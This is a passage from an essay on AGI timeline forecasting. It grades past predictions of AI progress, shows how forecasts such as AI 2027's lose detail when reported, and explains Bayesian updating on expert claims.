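There is a more detailed check of the four-month tournament of 2022, whose participants disagreed so much about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to have known answers. Four were about AI's results on tests, and these are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened:

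| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Much the same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who failed to foresee those advances was likely to get every question wrong. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). If the four could only happen together, the chance would be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably a good deal closer to 1 in 43, so the four misses are weaker evidence that superforecasters are bad at forecasting AI than four independent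 misses would be.

The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and making cheap green hydrogen, so they did not underrate technology in general. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

Some checks have found the forecasts more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers forecast 32 milestones. Based on about six years of evidence, including ChatGPT, it judged that the researchers had got the overall speed of progress "just right".

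More recently, 421 people filled in a survey about what AI would do in 2025. Most came through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
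| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

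The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, except on Cybench, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected much more public concern than there was. They were also overconfident about revenue: they could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and only 58% of the revenue ranges did. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, which is about right.

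### Todd's scorecard

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. In October 2026, he reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

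His own formal forecasts date from August 2025 or later, when he joined the LEAP panel:

| Measure | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
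| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI companies' annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was worse than it looks, because AI reached 97% more than three years before he expected it to, in 2030. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether this would last, he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He had also failed to see that, while scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

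Some forecasters did anticipate the progress on FrontierMath. The 421 people in the AI Digest's survey predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, months before most of LEAP's panel guessed less than 32% for the following year. The survey respondents were a self-selected group who expected fast progress, and progress was fast in this period.

Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, and scoring early overcounts forecasts that were too low. A low forecast fails as soon as AI passes it, but a high one can't fail until the year is over. This bias is too small to explain the gaps on the two tests, but it matters for revenue, where Todd suspects his own forecast of $225 billion will turn out too high. AGI dates have the opposite problem, because until AGI arrives, only dates that were too early can be proven wrong.

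Forecasts about the wider economy held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They deserve only modest credit for this, because simply predicting no change would also have been right. Forecasters have not yet shown that they can predict when such an effect will begin.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

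People who answered later did only a little better. The median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2027. The median chance for 2040 was 60%, which is the figure Murphy and colleagues highlight. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027. He calls that estimate "woefully off", though events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen.

Armstrong and Sotala explained in 2012 why this kind of question is hard by distinguishing insight from "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money. People can predict grind fairly well, they argued, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve an unsolved problem like the Riemann hypothesis. If nobody can predict when an insight will come, it could come decades early as well as late, though forecasters who think AGI needs new ideas often take this unpredictability as a reason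 to expect a long wait.

### Was *AI 2027* too fast?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described the near future in enough detail that readers could check it line by line. In February 2026, two of its five authors graded it themselves in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a "pace", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Overall, they found that the real world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had more data and revised the figure to about 75%.

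The 65% was an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median) from the same February data, though the two authors thought this a worse measure. The spread between items was wide:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The best score on SWE-Bench Verified should have risen from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it only got to 74.5%.
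- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, six months after the scenario came out. The scenario had allowed two.
- AI's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their popular chart, the one that matched no version of the model.

So the forecast looks right if you use the model, although the chart makes it look much too fast. By September 2026, the scenario was too slow on revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

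Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is a good result for this sort of forecast, and better than it sounds, because the authors should have expected events to run behind it. They have since added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to update the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and slower growth in computing power and staff would push that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The simpler version of the calculation, which puts the pace at 75%, gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. But they could only grade predictions about the period before AI had taken over much of the research. The later part of the scenario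 depends on how much faster research goes after that, and a good score for 2025 is little evidence about it.

### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will happen in 6 to 18. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks famous predictions. Of the five predictions settled by September 2026, only one had come true. The failures included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

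The website picks "the loudest public predictions", and bold claims fail more often than ordinary ones. It also has to decide what each claim meant. The fourth prediction it marks as failed came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training new ones. The website judged this by the number of radiologists, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair test of the career advice, but it doesn't measure whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do. The website's decision to mark Altman's prediction as failed is debatable too. *AI 2027* had made a similar prediction, that in 2025 AIs would "function more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo marked that passage as fairly accurate.

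Some forecasts have clearly been wrong. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. As Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, he had more or less moved the date back by two years. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply. Sceptics have been wrong too. According to Todd, when the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted AI's success in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

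AI company leaders' forecasts have been least accurate on jobs. In May 2026, a year after warning that entry-level jobs were at serious risk, Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Amodei had once said AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, but now thought automation might expand the work people do (Fortune, 2026). Both were wrong about how soon employers would need fewer people, even though they had been nearly right about how fast AI would improve.

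A much more important forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as a date for AGI and expresses scepticism about it. It says no other AI company is known to have an official date. Under Todd's rule, the two-year wait could become as long as six years, giving a range from early 2027 to early 2031. But he proposed the rule for forecasts of a few months, and nobody knows whether it works for longer ones.

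### From test scores to AGI

There is little good evidence for trusting the AGI timelines of the people who predicted test scores best. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

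One reason is that people can agree on how AI will score on benchmarks but disagree about what the scores imply about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil does, largely because he puts more trust in benchmarks as a guide to it. Both could predict every score perfectly for the next three years without learning which of them is right about AGI. A forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath has good reason to expect higher scores, but has reason to expect AGI sooner only if their AGI date depended on scores like these.

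The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group to believe on later dates.

The same doubt applies to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows how quickly their accuracy falls as questions become less traditional, and the question of when AGI will arrive is very untraditional.

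These failures are a reason to give less weight to any one person's date, but not to expect a later one. Suppose Omar tells Ines that AGI will probably arrive between 2033 and 2037, with a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. Ines thinks of all the failed predictions and decides that nobody can know the date so precisely. If Omar is simply overconfident, both of his 10% figures are too low, so she should raise the chance of AGI before 2033 as well, even though the predictions of the 1960s failed by being too early. If she ignores him altogether, she returns to her own median of 2035, which is also the middle of his range. Armstrong and Sotala likewise concluded from their 95 predictions that people should be much more uncertain about any AGI date. To expect a later date, Ines would need evidence that Omar's forecasts tend to be too early, and most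 of the forecasters Todd graded had been too late.

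## What is lost when a forecast becomes a public statement?

Omar gave Ines a range of years and a probability for each side of it. If he had been talking to a reporter, the story would probably have said that he expects AGI in 2035. A forecast can lose this detail without anyone being careless. Suppose Ines tells a friend in December 2026 that she gives even odds, by the end of 2035, to AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The friend tells a colleague that Ines's median for AGI is 2035. The colleague writes in a newsletter that Ines expects AGI in 2035, and two years later somebody quotes the newsletter. The quote omits the milestone, the percentile and the date of the forecast, and Ines may have changed her mind by then. Nobody after the friend had a chance to hear about her 15% for "never", her doubts about a slowdown or the month she spent on the forecast.

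*AI 2027* is a public example of all these losses, and its authors later published enough of their old forecasts for anyone to check what had been left out.

### Why *AI 2027* has 2027 in its title

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the authors began drafting the scenario in early 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that moving the story by a year would have been a lot of work. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year (his mode), so the authors kept it. The others had later medians, and Lifland's was 2031. One of the authors has since said that a year between their views would probably have been reasonable, but that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say seemed better than deciding by committee.

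They were open about all of this. The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Scott Alexander gave Kokotajlo's new median there and said that Alexander's own was later. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would go more slowly. He also admitted that they had kept the year partly because "it would be annoying to change".

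On the scenario's front page, however, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their "best guess". They say they stressed their uncertainty several times in the text, but they did not add the note about modes and medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. A reader who saw "best guess" under a title containing a year could easily have taken 2027 as the date they expected.

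A story also has to commit to details. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to get the most important points right, then filled in specifics they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving the AIs' exact goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. If a story has ten independent turning points and its authors are 80% sure of each, the chance that all ten come true is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). The authors accepted unlikely details because vague claims about the future are hard to dispute or score. They wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

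### The "delay" to 2034

The scenario reached people far outside AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Ross Douthat, host of the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, introduced it as a forecast that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027, which still presented the outcome as uncertain.

The magazine Inc. wrote in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (January 2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI companies are still automating their coding early that year, and superintelligence arrives around the end of it. The AIs kill nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

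The Inc. article was one of several that winter about Kokotajlo changing his mind, which he had done by a moderate amount. In November 2025 he posted that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030 with lots of uncertainty. The group released its new model a month later, and the headlines followed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, began with an expert who "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo's post, including his statement that the timelines were already longer at publication, but then contrasted the scenario's 2027 with a "revised prediction" of 2034 for superintelligence.

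AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists errors in the coverage. The group's new website let visitors run its model with their own assumptions, but by default it showed the result of Lifland's. Several reporters took this for Kokotajlo's view, which seems to be where 2034 came from, and compared it with the year he had earlier considered most likely. The difference between the two figures doesn't show how much either man's forecast changed, because the later one was the model's output from Lifland's assumptions, before he had corrected for the model's faults.

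The clarification also lists both men's medians for AGI, by which they mostly mean TED-AI, over several years. These are some of them:

| When they held the view | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

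Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Kokotajlo's mode moved by only about a year, to 2028, judging by the distribution of his that Toby Ord described in early 2026. The Independent's phrase, "about a three-year delay", was close to the truth, but any reader who subtracted 2027 from 2034 would have got seven years. The stories also left out that Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier by more than 40 years between 2018 and the end of 2022.

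Even the list has gaps of this kind. Lifland estimated the 2070 date from Kokotajlo's old entry on a forecasting site, which gave a 30% chance by 2040. Another of Kokotajlo's old dates was for a "point of no return" rather than for AGI. When the record gave only a year, Lifland assumed the middle of that year. He has also forgotten exactly why he changed some of his own figures.

The group accepts some blame, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It emailed each publication, and one replied, denying that its article contained any mistake.

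Coverage can keep repeating a forecast after the forecaster has revised it. In April 2026 the group brought its medians for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half, and by August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Yet in October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Less than a month later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development, which is close to Kokotajlo's view when the scenario came out.

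They published this under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", so this time the forecasters themselves, rather than a journalist, left out the probability and the condition. One critic, Tadepalli (2026), gave the range and the milestone correctly in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, but then summed them up as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". Superintelligence is a higher bar than TED-AI, and a 35% chance means that TED-AI probably won't come by then.

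The plan the group published in July 2026, *AI 2040*, seems likely to cause more confusion. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, but someone who has seen only the two titles might think the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

### Pressures on the people who speak

Reporters and readers caused most of these losses. But forecasters also decide whether to speak and what to say, and they face pressure on both decisions even when everyone is honest.

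An AI company can raise money and recruit staff more easily if people believe AGI is near, so its leaders have more reason to repeat an early date than a late one. They may fully believe the date, since someone who thought AGI was 50 years away would have been less likely to start the company. Its employees may not all agree, though, as Ryan Greenblatt pointed out for Redwood Research in November 2025 when he examined Anthropic's official forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027.

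Outsiders can be too suspicious of such forecasts when they ignore the milestones. In 2025 one critic noticed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put something like AGI two to three years away in 2023 and seemed to be saying the same thing 20 months later. Someone else looked up the two statements and found that they described different milestones, so the date had only seemed to slip. In 2023 Amodei meant an AI that would seem like a well-educated person during an hour's conversation, and in 2025 he meant a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The critic thought these sounded much the same, but an AI could easily chat well for an hour without being able to do original research.

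Academic researchers often have reasons to give a late date or no date at all. Ord says that scientists usually keep quiet until the evidence is strong, which he thinks is the wrong norm here because policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. A late date is also safer for a researcher's reputation, since someone who predicts 2060 is unlikely to look foolish soon unless AGI arrives before then.

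People who want to influence policy will stress whichever part of a distribution suits them, so an advocate of urgent action and an opponent could both quote Ines accurately.

Readers of *AI 2027* had a similar argument over its title. One thought the authors should have chosen a later year, because if 2027 passed uneventfully, people would dismiss them and miss the point. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn people that a danger may come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. One author remembered giving some weight to the need for a warning, but wasn't sure it had affected the choice.

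Even if everyone stated their views accurately, the public would hear an unrepresentative sample of them, because reporters and podcast hosts like guests who have striking opinions and can name a year. Suppose 100 researchers have median forecasts spread evenly from 2028 to 2067, with the middle of the group around 2048. If reporters call the ten with the earliest dates, everyone they quote will say 2031 or earlier. This may partly explain why AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a date in public name one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

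Lifland once tried to correct for this. According to the AI Futures Project, he assumed in 2021 that people in AI and AI safety were "selected for short timelines", and his own median was about 2060. The correction was sensible in principle, but he had no way to tell how large it should be. AI then advanced faster than he had expected, and by mid-2024 his median was 2035. He attributes the change partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

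People inside the AI companies also know things that outsiders don't, because they use new models and see internal results months before anyone else. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that if nobody at these companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some of them do expect one by then must count at least a little in its favour. The group gave this little weight, since many other researchers expected later dates.

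In November, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. The most aggressive of the group's August models had given this less than a 4% chance. Anthropic's own researchers were presumably less surprised. This doesn't make a chief executive's date for AGI reliable, but according to Todd, company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, so their record is no reason to ignore them.

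### Saying whose number it is

Listeners can't allow for these pressures unless they know where a number came from. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke advises people who haven't formed their own view to name the person they are following instead of just giving a year. Clarke's sample answers include one from a speaker who tried out a framework for half an hour, "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" (Ajeya Cotra's), and "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to".

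That last answer may be the most useful of the three, since it keeps the listener from counting the speaker's timeline as another independent estimate. Clarke worries that people become too sure of a date because they keep hearing it from others who all got it from the same few sources. He also wants listeners to ask anyone who states a timeline how they arrived at it.

Greenblatt deals with the same problem by usually stating probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to other people. In 2026 he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If he gave other experts their full weight, his median would be later and his distribution a bit wider, with more probability on very early dates too. He finds it hard to separate the two views completely, because he formed his own by talking to a lot of people.

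Suppose a researcher would say 2039 on her own, but hears a colleague say 2031 and settles on 2035. Someone who then averages the two public figures, 2035 and 2031, gets 2033. This counts the colleague's opinion three times as much as hers (¾ × 2031 + ¼ × 2039 = 2033), even though the person averaging meant to weigh them equally. Her independent 2039 would have been the right figure to give to a survey. A friend who wants career advice and won't ask anyone else is better off with 2035, because it draws on her colleague's knowledge as well as her own.

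### The case against giving a number

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who argued with Abram Demski about short timelines, doubts that people should state probabilities at all. In an earlier essay, he wrote that stating them seems to contribute to information cascades, in which people copy one another's opinions, and to "shallow coalition-forming". He also objected that a probability hides the useful part, which is the speaker's model of how AGI might come about, and mixes what the speaker has thought about with what they haven't. For example, his own estimate depended on how many people would be doing original research on AGI in 15 years, and he had no idea how many would. He still gave some numbers, including a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years.

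He is wary of exact milestones too. When people pressed him to name something AI wouldn't do soon, he suggested matching current language models after training on far less data. But he could already imagine someone passing this test by training a small model on the internal workings of a large one, which wouldn't be the advance he had in mind.

Numbers can spread without the reasoning behind them, and they can change when repeated, as Demski's 50% did when Benson-Tilsen quoted it. Vague words spread just as easily and are harder to check. Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, while some of its other statements used phrases like "could" or "pretty well on track". Greenblatt thought "we expect" sounded like more than 50% and the other phrases perhaps like more than 25%. He had to choose a figure himself and settled on about 50%.

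Greenblatt also had to choose his own test for whether the forecast had failed. He counts it as a clear failure if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, or the remote part of most other scientific research, or the great majority of remote office jobs. What we should learn from a failure depends on how likely Anthropic thought the forecast was to come true, which it didn't say. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 50% is wrong half the time, and one who says 90% is wrong one time in ten. Because Anthropic wrote only "we expect", its critics could call a miss a serious error, while its defenders could call it a 50% forecast that happened to be wrong. Greenblatt gave the forecast only a 6% chance at the time, but he still thought the company deserved some credit for making one.

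Benson-Tilsen's figures were useful in a similar way. When a reader later asked whether his timelines were still so long, he replied that his median was definitely after 2035, and that some of his statements had been unclear because he had left out a condition. He had meant to assume no pause and roughly the same mix of people doing the research. This also answers much of his worry about the things he has no model of, since he can state them as conditions. His point about hidden models is a good argument for giving reasons along with the number. It would be an argument for leaving the number out only if people who heard "soon" or "not for a long time" then asked for the model, and there is little sign that they do.

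### "AGI in 2030", written out

Suppose a researcher called Leah tells an interviewer "AGI in 2030". Her full forecast might be:

> As of December 2026, I think there's a 25% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to do nearly all remote jobs as well as a good professional, at no greater cost. I'd say 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2037. These estimates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. If I allow for a slowdown, my median is 2032. I've spent about 20 hours on this. From my own reading, I would have put the no-slowdown median at 2033, but I moved it to 2030 because I trust the AI Futures Project on how fast research is speeding up.

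This takes most of a minute to say, so an interviewer will probably cut it. Leah can prepare by choosing her own short version, one that is hard to reduce to a single year in a headline: "If nobody slows it down, I'd say there's a one in four chance that AI can do almost any remote job by 2028, and three in four by 2037."

Some listeners will find even this too vague. One person who had been saying "it could well be between 2030 and 2040" complained to Ord that it came across as "pathetically vague". Ord suggested saying instead that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easier to follow because it gives a rough likelihood for each date, but it still doesn't explain what counts as AGI.

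How long Leah spent on her forecast and how much she deferred to other people matter most to other forecasters, and to anyone else who will combine her view with several more. Someone choosing a degree course doesn't need these details. Anything she publishes should include its date and a link to her latest forecast, as the front page of *AI 2027* now does.

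## How much should one researcher's estimate change your own?

Leah's careful statement tells her listeners what she believes, but they still have to decide how far to move towards it. Suppose you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and an AI researcher tells you that it will. You need to estimate how likely she was to say this if AGI really is going to arrive by then, and how likely she was to say it if it isn't. **Bayes' rule**, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, needs only these two figures and your starting point:

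odds after = odds before × (chance she says it if it's true ÷ chance she says it if it's false)

The fraction in brackets is the **likelihood ratio**. Your 30% equals odds of 30 to 70, so a ratio of 2 would change the odds to 60 to 70, which is a probability of about 46%.

A researcher can't observe the future, so her statement about when AGI will arrive is evidence only if something already true, such as how well an unreleased model works, affects both the arrival date and what she says. The formula for updating your estimate doesn't include her confidence or sincerity.

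### Three people say "by 2030"

The percentages here are invented:

| Speaker | Says it if it's true | Says it if it's false | Ratio | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% |
| Casual estimate | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Considered forecast with private information | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | 52% |

The first speaker might be a company founder who has said "by 2030" in every interview for years, so you learn nothing about AGI from hearing it again. The second has used the latest models and has a rough impression of progress, which is slightly more likely to suggest an early date if AGI is near than if it is far off. The third has spent months on the question and has seen results that you haven't.

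You can check the middle row by counting. Out of 1,000 possible futures, AGI arrives by 2030 in 300, and the casual speaker says "by 2030" in 180 of them. She also says it in 280 of the other 700, where AGI arrives later or never. So she says it in 460 futures and is right in 180 of them, or 39%.

If hearing someone say "by 2030" would move you to an earlier date, hearing them say "later" should move you to a later one. With the same percentages, "later" should lower your estimate to 22% if it comes from the casual speaker and to 13% if it comes from the considered forecaster. A listener who takes early dates seriously but ignores late ones from the same person will drift towards early dates whatever the truth is.

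Usually you won't know which kind of speaker you have met. If she is equally likely to be the founder who always says "by 2030" or the considered forecaster, your estimate after hearing "by 2030" should be 37%, which is less than halfway from 30% to 52%. The founder was certain to say it and the forecaster wasn't, so hearing it makes the founder the more likely speaker.

You can only guess the table's percentages for a real person. One way is to imagine that AI progress had stalled over the past year and ask whether this person would now be saying something different.

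### Evidence you had already counted

The ratio depends on what you knew beforehand. If you read a researcher's forecast in August and hear them repeat it on a podcast in September, you could have predicted what you heard, so the ratio is 1.

It is harder to notice that you already have part of someone's evidence. Suppose the considered forecaster's ratio of 2.5 comes from two things, the public trend in AI's time horizon (a ratio of 2) and private test results (a ratio of 1.25). If you had never heard of the trend, your estimate should rise from 30% to 52%. If your 30% already accounted for the trend, only the private results are new to you, and your estimate should rise to 35%, because raising it to 52% would count the trend twice.

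The same applies if you already know where a speaker got her date. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) used Bayes' rule to show that someone's agreement with an expert you have already heard adds no evidence if she is just as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Even if she agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, her agreement is worthless as evidence if her disagreements have nothing to do with the expert's mistakes.

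But a person who starts from someone else's view can still add evidence for it. Goldman's example is a person who listens to an expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert hadn't considered, and agrees only after finding answers to them. Her agreement is some evidence that the expert is right, because she could have caught a mistake and didn't.

### What makes a speaker worth listening to

Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the two experts' arguments, interests, biases and track records, as well as how many other experts agree with each of them and what other experts think of their competence.

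He thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people today can check a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it was right. Similarly, few people in 2024 could have judged whether AI was two years or thirty from solving a famous mathematical problem, but now it is easy to see who was closer. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, but records on nearer questions can at least show whether a forecaster learns from mistakes. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his two main errors about AI trends, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

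Inside access can raise the ratio a lot, but how much depends on what the insiders were asked. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used a model. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. In October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions in informal polls to report that the latest model made their own work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculated that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and doubted that the staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their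 colleagues to keep the newest AI. By the same calculation, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI, so the total benefit must be larger, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows that you may learn little from an insider's number unless you know what question it answered.

Time spent on a forecast matters only if it could have changed the answer. Ines's month of work would count for more if she had been willing to end up with an estimate of 2031 or 2045.

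It is hard to tell from outside whether two people's estimates are independent. *Deference on AI timelines*, a survey from October 2022, asked 91 volunteers from two internet forums whom they deferred to most about AGI timelines. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. If you had already read Cotra's forecast and then asked one of these volunteers for an estimate that autumn, there was a fair chance that the answer was based on hers.

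Incentives can make people likely to give a particular answer whether or not it is true. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A favourable report from a drug company is therefore weak evidence, while an unfavourable one is surprising and probably worth reading. Similarly, a claim that AGI is near is weak evidence when it comes from the chief executive of an AI company, but a chief executive who tells investors that AGI is further off than they hope is probably worth listening to.

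Some people move their estimate later when a chief executive names an early date. Distrusting a speaker is normally a reason to leave your estimate unchanged. Moving it later is right only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that the executive is more likely to name an early date when AGI is far away than when it is near. That could happen if, for instance, a company makes bigger promises when its research is going badly, but you would need some reason to think so.

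The last thing to look for is reasons you can check. If you can follow the argument yourself, you can update on it directly, and the speaker's opinion adds little except reassurance that you understood it. If you can't follow it, you can still watch how people respond to objections. Goldman thinks it is a sign of greater expertise when one side keeps answering objections and the other can't. Most readers of titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model couldn't have checked the code, but they could see Eli Lifland concede several points. That gave them good reason to trust titotal on those points, and some reason to trust Lifland a little more on the points he didn't concede. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a practised debater, which should probably worry people who mostly hear forecasters on podcasts.

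### Building AI and forecasting it

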